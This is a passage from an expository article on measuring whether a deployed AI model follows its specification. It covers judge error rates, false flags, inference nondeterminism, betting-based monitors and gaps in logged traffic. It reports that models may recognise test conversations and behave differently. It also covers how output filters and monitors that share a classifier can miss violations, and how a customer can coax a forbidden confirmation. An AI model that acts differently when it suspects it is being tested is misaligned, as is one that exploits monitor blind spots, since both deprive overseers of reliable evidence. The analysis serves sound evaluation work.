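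The main measure, three-way consistency, takes the specification, the model and the judge from the same developer. A developer's model should at least satisfy that developer's specification according to its own judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A developer can't easily blame an outside judge for a bad score, but a good score may only mean that the model and the judge misread the specification in the same way. Averaging the verdicts of three developers' judges gave similar results.

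Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant responses, so these figures are not violation rates for ordinary traffic. A different selection of prompts would have given different scores.

Some clauses translate into events fairly easily. OpenAI's document asks the model to keep most refusals to one sentence, and Ahmed and colleagues found this statement straightforward to evaluate. A labeller has to recognise a refusal and count its sentences. The same statement also forbids preachy refusals and allows longer ones in risky situations, and those parts are harder to label. Guo and Wolfe (2026) give another example, from OpenAI's own test suite, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A developer instructs the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Any reply other than one haiku is a violation. The clause under test tells the model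 to follow all applicable instructions, so it translates into an event only when someone supplies a particular instruction.

Checking other clauses takes judgement. Under OpenAI's document, the model should be "rationally optimistic". In a test where a student sought encouragement after failing an exam, GPT-4.1 broke this clause by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered more balanced encouragement. A list of forbidden phrases would not reliably separate these two responses.

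Applying the clause on preventing imminent harm also takes judgement, and the judges seem to have misapplied it. Under the clause, a model should help in dangerous situations but give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the clause's wording, which the judges applied too literally. The low scores were therefore poor evidence that the models had ignored the danger.

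### What newer adherence studies add

Guo and Wolfe tried to reduce such misreadings with a short rubric for each test. Their suite has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. For each prompt, the team wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the rubric led to the same verdicts. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the suite does not weight prompts by importance or by how often the situations arise.

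Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked three language models which ones an assistant could obey or break in a single response or tool call. The models accepted 68% of the obligations from the OpenAI and Anthropic documents but only 25% of those from financial conduct rules, which mostly bind firms. A human expert agreed with almost all the acceptances they checked from the AI developers' documents but would also have accepted over half of the rejected items, so the true share for those documents is probably higher than 68%.

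Turning clauses into test rules also introduced errors. The extracted rules were faithful in 94.6% of the cases checked, but they tended to omit qualifiers. If "typically" is dropped from the clause on short refusals, every long refusal counts as a violation, even where the original clause allows one. Rhodes and Singer conclude that their violation rates are inflated.

Re-scoring stored responses with judges from three companies hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved one model's score by up to 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o broke the firmest rules in OpenAI's document at a rate of 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. A buyer choosing between models can still use the ranking, but a retailer can't rely on such variable scores to enforce rule 3, which sets an absolute limit of 2%.

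GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* lists how to evaluate adherence as an open question. Until better methods exist, anyone who reports a violation rate also needs to report the judge's errors.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a labeller with low error rates can produce mostly false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose the refund assistant breaks rule 1 in 0.1% of conversations. The labeller and monitor together flag 95% of the conversations that break the rule (their sensitivity) and 1% of those that do not (their false-alarm rate). In 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

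| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 broken | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Rule 1 followed | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flags, 999 (about 91%) are false. Better sensitivity would barely help, because even a labeller that caught all 100 violations would produce the same 999 false flags. To make half the flags correct, the retailer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.095%.

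Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation is hard to achieve. If the labeller mislabels 1% of replies as confirmations, and its errors are independent, a conversation with five replies before the order number has a 4.9% chance of a false flag.

### Correcting a rate

The retailer can still estimate the violation rate if it knows how often the labeller errs. Let *v* be the true violation rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of conversations flagged. Flags come from detected violations and from false alarms, so

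*q* = *sv* + *f*(1 − *v*), and therefore *v* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *q* is 1.094%, so *v* = (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction also weakens the evidence on rule 3. With error-free labels, 20 refusals among 500 valid requests would be strong evidence of a breach (a p-value of 0.003). But if a labeller with the same error rates counts the refusals, an assistant at the limit would have 2.88% of its replies labelled as refusals, and about 9% of samples would contain 20 or more. The corrected estimate is 3.2% instead of 4%, and the retailer no longer has a strong case.

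When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on the labeller's false-alarm rate, *f*. If *f* were really 0.9%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.21%, twice the true figure. If it were 1.1%, the estimate would fall slightly below zero. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 hand-checked compliant conversations.

Reading only the 1,094 flagged conversations would be much easier. If the readers find 95 real violations, dividing 95 by the labeller's sensitivity of 0.95 gives an estimated total of 100. The retailer still has to know the sensitivity, which it can measure only on conversations that contain violations. It may have to plant some violations, as Yang and colleagues did, and hope that the labeller catches real ones as often as planted ones.

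### A verdict on one conversation

The correction subtracts the expected number of false flags from the total, but it doesn't identify which flags are false. About 999 of the 1,094 flags are false, so a flagged conversation picked at random has only an 8.7% chance of being a real violation. A flag alone is therefore not enough for the retailer to accuse the provider.

Running the labeller again helps only with random errors. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five scores from the same grader, which smooths out variation between runs but doesn't correct sentences the grader consistently misreads. Adding a second labeller with the same error rates would help much more if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both would then flag about 90 of the real violations and only 10 compliant conversations. But if half of the false alarms came from wording that misled both labellers, about 500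 false flags would remain.

A person can settle most cases by reading the messages. A premature "Your refund of £40 is on its way" breaks rule 1 regardless of the labeller's error rate. But the retailer and the provider may disagree about whether "We'll refund you if the parcel reaches us by Friday" confirms a refund, even if they agree that the assistant wrote it. The retailer can avoid that dispute only by defining *confirm* in the specification before the conversation, with examples of conditional, partial and retracted promises.

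## What random outputs do to a verdict

Even if the retailer and its provider agree on every label, an unchanged model may answer the same request differently from one day to the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how providers run their machines.

The deliberate part is sampling. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual softmax formula for the probability of each possible next token *i*, where *z*ᵢ is the token's score, or logit:

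*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours high scores. Suppose a token that begins a request for the order number scores 5 points more than one that begins a confirmation. At *T* = 1, the first token is about 148 times as likely as the second. The ratio falls to 12 at *T* = 2 and rises to 22,000 at *T* = 0.5. At temperature 0, the model takes the token with the highest score.

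### Variation that nobody intends

A model should give the same answer every time at temperature 0, but hosted services often give different ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test with a large open-weight Qwen model. At temperature 0, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

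The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the fastest order of addition on a graphics processor depends on the batch size. Heavier traffic can therefore change the last digits of the logits. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

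Thinking Machines Lab thinks varying batch size is the main reason hosted models are unpredictable at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues add that successive requests may go to different processors. They sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the log probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

### What deterministic inference would fix

Engineers can remove the batch effect by fixing the order of addition. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the fix slows inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in throughput, the number of tokens a server can produce per second. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer slowed the whole batch of 11 and cut throughput by 56%. The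 paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification instead of live service.

A fixed batch order is also not enough. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a whole serving system as deterministic if, under a fixed configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce bit-identical logits at every position both reach. The sampler state includes the source of random numbers, so even a model at temperature 1 can meet this definition.

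Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind, including those where the server split a long prompt into pieces or reused stored results from an earlier request. They also built their own engine with machine-checked proofs, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

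Determinism would help the retailer in a dispute, because the provider could replay a premature confirmation exactly if it had recorded the sampler state. Without a replay, the provider may rerun the conversation 100 times, see no violation and doubt the retailer's log. But a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in 100 reruns, so failing to reproduce it is very weak evidence that it never happened.

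A deterministic system can still produce the wrong outputs, as Qin and colleagues note. The assistant might break the rules by confirming a refund too early every time it received a particular message. Conversations would also still differ, because customers word their requests differently and normally get different random numbers.

### Why ioco fails almost every sampled model

The proof by Zekri and colleagues implies that a model that samples without a cut-off can follow any message with any reply. After the trace *request?*, it could ask for the order number, confirm the refund, refuse it, hand the case over or talk about the weather. It could also end its reply before writing a word, which a proxy may record as δ. The set **out**(*i* **after** *request?*) therefore contains nearly every label in the vocabulary, while the specification allows only *ask!*. The same happens after every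 trace where the specification forbids something, so the retailer could have predicted before the first conversation that a model sampled this way conforms under ioco only to a specification that forbids nothing.

The word "nearly" is there because computers round very small probabilities to zero. In common 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a token's logit is roughly 100 × *T* below the highest one. At temperature 1 that is a gap of about 100 points, which would be extreme, but at temperature 0.1 a gap of about 10 is enough. A customer cannot see the logits or the number format, so they cannot rely on these zeros.

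A passive monitor has only the traces that occur, so it reports no fault on the same model until a forbidden output appears. If a model breaks rule 1 in a fraction *v* of independent conversations, the first violation takes 1/*v* conversations on average. That is ten conversations if *v* is one in ten, and ten million if *v* is one in ten million. The monitor's report therefore depends heavily on how often the model breaks the rule, even though frequency is not part of the relation being checked.

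### Cut-offs, filters and labels

The general argument that the model must fail doesn't apply when providers cut off unlikely tokens, as many do. They keep only the *k* most likely tokens at each step (top-*k* sampling), or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-*p* sampling).

Truncated sampling does not guarantee that the model conforms, however. The label *request?* covers every wording of a refund request, so to conform, the model must be unable to confirm a refund prematurely after any of them. A customer who writes "Reply with the words: your refund is confirmed" may make those tokens the most likely. The cut-off also applies to tokens, not events, so it can exclude a rare word and still leave many ways to confirm a refund in common ones. Conformance is therefore an open question under truncated sampling instead of a certain failure, and the retailer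 still has only its log as evidence.

A stronger objection is that an output filter, such as a proxy that blocks premature confirmations, changes which system the retailer is checking. The implementation is then the model together with the filter, and the output set no longer contains *confirm!*, however likely the model is to write it. Filtering works well for tool calls, which a program can read exactly. It is less reliable for ordinary sentences, because a model that can produce every wording can produce some that the filter misses. If the retailer's monitor uses the same classifier as the filter, it will miss them too, and the log will show perfect compliance even when the assistant has confirmed prematurely.

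Checking events instead of strings does not solve the problem with ioco, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. If 50,000 different wordings of a premature confirmation each have a probability of one in a billion, a premature confirmation occurs about once in 20,000 replies.

A strict "never" therefore makes sense for a filter or a tool, while a requirement on the model's own text needs a rate. Monitors for probabilistic models can handle both kinds of requirement. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) treats the specification as a set of allowed probability distributions after each history. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as it sees an outcome with zero probability under all of them. For any other outcome, it has to accumulate evidence.

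### What a single conversation can decide

One correctly labelled premature confirmation shows that the model violates rule 1 as the retailer wrote it, even if the provider is right that the reply was a one-in-a-million output. If the rule had allowed premature confirmations "in at most one conversation in 10,000", the same reply would be only weak evidence of a violation.

Whether a conversation satisfies Rule 2 is settled by the third reply, but conversations that are identical before then might still have different outcomes. A single missed deadline shows that the assistant doesn't always follow the rule as written, while a decision made in time shows only that it met the deadline in that conversation.

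No single conversation can decide rule 3. Even a model at the rule's limit could refuse three valid requests in a row, with a probability of 8 in a million. A verdict on rule 3 can be wrong however long the log is, so the retailer has to decide how large a probability of error it will accept.

### How long a rare violation stays hidden

Suppose the assistant breaks rule 1 in a fraction *v* of conversations and the conversations are independent. The probability that a sample of *n* conversations contains at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The second column below shows this probability for *v* = 1 in 10,000.

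| Conversations | Chance of at least one violation at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit on the rate if there are none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.003% |

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations may not appear in a log of 10,000. Logs of that length contain one violation on average, but some contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

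The third column instead gives the upper limit that a clean log places on an unknown violation rate. Setting (1 − *v*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *v* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one log in twenty would be clean. A single violation in the log raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

The retailer also needs to count only the conversations in which the assistant could break rule 1. If 80% of customers give their order number in the first message, only the other 20% give it that opportunity. A log of 30,000 conversations with no violations then contains 6,000 opportunities, so the limit on the violation rate is 1 in 2,000 per opportunity. If the labeller misses some violations, the limits are weaker still.

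### When conversations are not independent

These figures can be far too optimistic when conversations are not independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's interactions form a dependent process, since users adapt to earlier answers, information sources change and providers update their models. Batching also links unrelated users' conversations, though only through the last digits of the logits.

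Suppose the 30,000 clean conversations came from 3,000 customers with ten conversations each. In the worst case, a customer's way of writing determines whether all ten conversations break rule 1 or none do. The log then counts as only 3,000 independent observations. The upper limit rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the chance of catching a fault that affects one customer in 10,000 falls from 95% to 26%.

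Real traffic probably lies somewhere between this and full independence. Survey statisticians, who often interview several people from the same household, divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 30,000 conversations are worth about 15,800. (The formula describes the precision of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide for a log with no violations.)

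Violations can also cluster in time. An average of 1 in 10,000 over a million conversations could mean 100 violations in one hour and none at any other time. A retailer that samples only weekday mornings may miss that hour. It would learn more from the same number of conversations if it spread them over many days and took only one from each customer.

### Why checking every day causes false alarms

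A retailer will probably check its log before it has collected the planned number of conversations. Suppose it tests rule 3 every evening on that day's requests, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent days, an assistant exactly at the limit has a 79% chance of causing at least one false alarm. If the retailer instead tests the whole log so far each evening, the chance is lower because the tests overlap, but it still keeps rising as the checks continue.

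The p-values that Younes calculates assume that the number of traces does not depend on the results. A retailer that keeps reading traces until the refusals look excessive, and then calculates a p-value, breaks this assumption.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common way of checking whether a language-model judge still agrees with human ratings. The method compares recent scores with a baseline and repeats a 5% significance test after every new observation. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset raised the alarm before the change.

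### Testing by betting

Some tests remain valid however often someone checks the results. They are easiest to understand as a series of bets. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the assistant keeps to the rule. After each observation, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by a payoff that depends on the outcome. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that if the claim is true, the expected payoff is at most 1, whatever has happened so far.

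A gambler who can make only fair bets cannot expect to get richer. Under Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α* if the claim is true. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, the retailer raises the alarm when the wealth reaches £20. Because the limit covers the whole run, the retailer can check every evening, or after every conversation, and stop at any time.

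*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) defines an e-process as a non-negative running score that never exceeds the wealth from such a game and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is true. The gambler's wealth is the simplest example.

For rule 3, the claim is that the assistant refuses each valid request with a probability of at most 2%. Suppose the retailer suspects that the true figure is 4%. It can compare the two probabilities to set the payoffs:

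- After a refusal, multiply the wealth by 0.04/0.02 = 2.
- After any other decision, multiply it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

At a refusal rate of exactly 2%, the expected payoff is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates the gambler loses on average.

Suppose the assistant has refused 3 of the first 50 valid requests. The wealth is 2³ × (0.96/0.98)⁴⁷, or £3.04. If the assistant refuses the next request, the wealth doubles to £6.07; otherwise it falls to £2.97. Both amounts are below £20, so the retailer keeps watching.

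After 500 requests with 20 refusals, the gambler's wealth is about £53 and the retailer can raise the alarm. In a single test planned for 500 requests, 16 refusals would have been enough at the 5% level. With this bet, 16 refusals leave the gambler with £3, and it takes 19 to pass £20. The bet requires three more refusals because it lets the retailer check the results at any time, but the retailer may be able to stop much sooner if the refusals come quickly.

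### Choosing the bet

A fair bet can still be useless. The retailer could choose a bet that pays 50 after a refusal and nothing otherwise. At a refusal rate of 4% its expected payoff is 2, but the gambler loses everything the first time a customer gets a refund. Kurečka and colleagues therefore judge a bet by the average logarithm of its payoff, which determines how fast wealth grows over many rounds. The approximate number of rounds before an alarm is the logarithm of 20 divided by this growth rate.

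By this measure, the retailer's bet takes about 380 requests if the true refusal rate is 4%, and about 3,800 if it is 3%. A bet designed for 3% would take about 1,350 requests at that rate. The retailer doesn't know the true rate, but it can split the initial £1 among several gamblers with different bets and add up their wealth. The total is still fair, and the most successful gambler soon holds most of the money.

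Kurečka and colleagues use 300 such gamblers in a monitor that can also take account of the situation before each bet. In one example, a simulated agent walks along a line while an unexpected wind pushes it to the right. A monitor with advance information about the wind would need about 130 steps to raise the alarm. Theirs took about 350 when it could use the agent's position, compared with 2,100 for an older design that learned each possible move separately.

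Another older design used only the expected probability of each outcome. It took about 1,200 steps to detect the wind when the agent mostly walked left. When the agent walked left and right equally often, this monitor could not detect the wind, because the errors in the two directions cancelled out. A retailer that wanted at most 2% refusals in every language could make the same mistake by measuring a single rate across all languages. With equal traffic in French and English, an assistant that refused 4% of French requests and no English ones would pass.

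The retailer can also bet in favour of the assistant. To show that the violation rate for rule 1 is below 1 in 10,000, it bets against the claim that the rate is at least that high. Each clean conversation multiplies the wealth by 1/0.9999, and one violation reduces it to zero. The wealth reaches £20 after about 30,000 clean conversations, the same number as in the earlier calculation. The retailer can therefore check every day whether the log is still clean without penalty, as long as it chose the limit of 1 in 10,000 beforehand.

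Betting also relaxes the assumption of independence. The payoffs only have to be fair given everything that has happened so far, and Kurečka and colleagues let the probabilities depend on that history. But this makes the claim under test stricter, because the limit has to hold for each output rather than on average. If the order database fails for an afternoon and causes 15 refusals in a row, the retailer's bet multiplies the wealth by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, and almost certainly sets off the alarm. The alarm would be correct in that refusals were far too likely that afternoon, but the average for the month might still be below 2%. A retailer whose contract limits the monthly average needs a test of averages.

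### Monitoring with few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests such an average with very few human labels. At each step, the monitor receives 15 items that only a model has labelled and one that both the model and a person have labelled. It averages the model's labels on the 15 items, then adds the human label minus the model label on the other item. Suppose that, over many steps, the model found failures in 5% of the items that only it labelled. If it also found failures in 4% of the items with both labels, and people found them in 3%, the estimate would be 5 + (3 − 4) = 4%.

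The monitor raises an alarm when a lower limit on the running average failure rate exceeds an upper limit on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Both limits allow for sampling error, and the lower one is valid at every step. The guarantee holds even if the model's labels are poor, because the human labels correct their bias.

In a test with a small question-answering model, Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. Better labelling models reduced the average from about 509 steps with the weakest to 450 with GPT-4.1. The gain is modest, and the monitor needed several hundred human labels first. The default setting also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is probably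 too high for a retailer that wants to make a formal complaint.

If the labeller is itself a hosted model, an alarm may mean that the labeller has changed rather than the assistant. Li distinguishes these cases with 200 "anchors", old items that people have already rated. After every fifth new item, the current labeller rates one of the anchors again, and an e-process tracks how far its ratings have moved from the human ones. The anchors don't depend on the current assistant, so only a change in the labeller can affect their ratings.

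This e-process raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with the 75% and 67% for repeated significance tests. When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. It missed the change in the other ten but never attributed it to the assistant. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it made the assistant appear to get worse, but the monitor still attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

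The number of anchors strongly affected the verdict. In a test on the first dataset with an artificially harsh judge, a monitor that used 50 anchors and checked after every twentieth item blamed the assistant in 48 of 60 runs. A retailer that used too few anchors could therefore complain to its provider about a fault in its own labeller.

### Monitoring for changes nobody specified

All these monitors track something their designers chose in advance. The monitor in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) learns what to track from the data. It starts with 30 examples from before any change. As new texts arrive, it estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell the earlier texts from the later ones. It then bets that the next text will look like the later ones. In one version, a language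 model proposes yes-or-no questions for the classifier, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

They tried this on clinical notes that an AI system had drafted at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change much sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. After the update, doctors had to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material less often, so the change that set off the alarm was an improvement. A retailer could use such a monitor to decide when to look more closely, but not to show that the assistant had broken a rule.

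The guarantee is also weaker than the one Ville's inequality gives. Zhou and colleagues control the average time to a false alarm, so a monitor that runs for long enough will eventually raise one. Their proof requires independent observations and holds exactly only as the number of initial examples approaches infinity, although 30 were enough in their experiments.

### Raising the alarm during a conversation

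A retailer may also want to stop a conversation that is going wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues built a monitor for this, which reads a score from a language-model judge after each step of an agent's work. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio is an e-process if the estimate is exact, but it never is, so their preferred version sets the alarm threshold from successful runs in a calibration set. It needs at least 59 such runs to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule. Across six datasets and three agents, it detected more failures than simpler rules and controlled false alarms better.

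Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, doubt that more complex monitors are necessary. Their monitor raises the alarm the first time a safety score falls below a single threshold, which they also set from labelled examples. On mathematical problems, the more complex monitors caught more wrong solutions but took much longer. With one of the two models, the version of the e-process monitor that relied on Ville's inequality also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% settings, probably because the inequality holds for exact e-processes and this one was an estimate. The version with the calibrated threshold stayed within its limit.

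The quality of the score made more difference than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset when they used a classifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another when they used a general-purpose safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tested the model's own token probabilities, which it already produces as it generates text. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, these probabilities caught roughly half of the wrong mathematical solutions, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%.

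## What the observed traffic leaves out

Even with an accurate labeller and a valid test, a retailer can judge only the conversations in its log. Customers choose what to ask and when to leave. The retailer's software determines which details the log includes, and other companies' software may alter a request after the retailer records it.

### Requests that customers rarely make

Version B of the refund assistant pays anyone who claims to work for the retailer, but it looks faultless in a log where nobody makes that claim. OpenAI has the same difficulty with far more traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million; the chance is about 10%.

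The retailer can make the rare request itself. Suppose its staff run 300 test conversations that contain the claim, and the assistant pays out in 285 of them. If one real customer in 100,000 makes the claim, the assistant breaks rule 1 in this way about once in 105,000 conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the retailer would need a log of more than 300,000 conversations with no such violation to rule out a rate that high.

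Williams and colleagues suggest a more general version of this method, oversampling the situations where failures are likely and then correcting the total for the oversampling. But someone has to think of those situations first, and the correction requires an estimate of how often they arise in real traffic.

Test conversations may also be easy to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of standard evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers therefore cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the model under test write the next reply. With this method, the rate of signs that the model suspected a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic.

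A retailer could take a conversation history that occurs only once in its log, send it to the assistant 1,000 times, and measure how often the assistant refuses. Passive checking cannot do this. However, the test covers only the next reply, and only after histories that customers have already produced.

### When the mix of requests changes

Suppose the assistant refuses 1% of valid requests from people who bought the goods themselves, but 8% from people who received them as gifts. Gift returns are rare in October and common in January.

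| | Refusal rate | Share of valid requests in October | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own purchases | 1% | 95% | 70% |
| Gifts | 8% | 5% | 30% |
| All valid requests | | 1.35% refused | 3.1% refused |

The last row is the average of the two refusal rates, weighted by each kind's share of requests: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35% in October. The assistant meets rule 3's limit of 2% in October and exceeds it in January, although it treats each kind of request as before. The overall rate crosses the limit when gift requests make up one in seven of the total.

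Reliability engineers call this mix of requests the operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the idea to language models and warns that a test with a different profile can bias the estimated failure rate. A retailer that sells mostly gifts could therefore correctly measure a high refusal rate for a model that another retailer correctly finds satisfactory.

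Williams and colleagues found similar variation in ChatGPT. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the typical variation during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests may explain part of this, but OpenAI also updated system prompts and other settings during these deployments.

If the retailer knows January's mix of requests, it can reweight October's results. Each gift request counts six times (30% divided by 5%), and each of the others counts about 0.74 times. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives two conditions for this method: the old data must cover every category in the new mix, and behaviour within each category must stay the same.

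Even when both conditions hold, the result is imprecise if a category contains few requests. A log of 500 valid requests in October contains about 25 from people with gifts. If the assistant refused two of these, the 95% confidence interval for the gift refusal rate runs from 1% to 26%. The forecast for January then runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, even if the 1% refusal rate for other requests is exact. Collecting more gift requests would help the retailer more than recording another month of ordinary traffic.

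Often nobody knows the future mix of requests. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates a failure probability for each category and combines them, treating the mix as uncertain rather than fixed. If the retailer expects gifts to make up between 5% and 30% of requests, the overall refusal rate lies between 1.35% and 3.1%, so the retailer cannot know in advance whether the assistant will meet the specification.

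Reweighting also cannot correct for changed behaviour within a category. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that act only on cases where they are confident enough. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of cases. When the correct outcomes changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting could not correct for the change because nothing in the requests revealed it. If gift returns in January involve more lost receipts than in October, the 8% refusal rate may no longer apply, and the retailer needs new labels to find out.

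A contract could avoid part of this dispute by setting a separate limit for each category. Otherwise a provider may fail in January with the same model that passed in October, or pass because a month had few difficult requests.

### Conversations that stop early

Younes shows how unfinished traces can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, a system had to switch from state 0 to state 1 within 100 time units with probability at least 0.9, but the true probability was 0.63. If recording stops before time 50, on average 39 traces in 100 show the switch. The other 61 are undetermined, since the switch might still come before time 100.

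If the checker drops the 61 undecided traces, all 39 remaining traces satisfy the property. At a true probability of 0.9, the chance of 39 successes out of 39 is 0.9³⁹, or 0.0164, so the checker wrongly accepts the property with a convincing p-value. This happens because a trace that ends at time 50 can show success but never failure.

If the checker keeps the 61, the true number of successes could be anything from 39 to 100. The p-value for "holds" then lies between 0.00003 and almost 1, and the p-value for "does not hold" lies between practically 0 and 1, so neither helps the checker decide.

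The same choice arises with the relaxed form of rule 2, which requires a decision or handover within three replies for at least 95% of refund requests. Suppose the log contains 1,000 requests.

| Reply | Customers who received it | Decision or handover | No decision, customer left | No decision, customer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | deadline passed | 20 in total |

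The assistant met the deadline for 800 requests and missed it for 20. In the other 180, the customer left while the assistant still had at least one reply left in which to meet it. Depending on how those 180 would have ended, the success rate across all 1,000 requests could be anywhere from 80% to 98%. Leaving them out gives a rate of 800 out of 820, or 97.6%, which makes the assistant appear to comply comfortably.

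Survival analysis, a statistical method for data with unfinished observations, gives an estimate between these extremes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to study when agents end a task. Runs that reach the 20-step limit without ending count as "censored", meaning that it is unknown whether or when they would have ended.

For rule 2, the Kaplan–Meier method calculates the share of customers receiving each reply who still had no decision after it. Multiplying these shares gives 500/1,000 × 200/400 × 20/120 = 4.2%, so the estimated success rate is 95.8%, just above the limit.

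The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the customers who left would have fared like those who stayed. That is reasonable when every run stops at the same step, but customers may leave because the assistant isn't making progress. To meet the 95% limit, at least 150 of the 180 who left would have had to get a decision in time. The estimate implies about 158, so the verdict would change if the true number were only nine lower.

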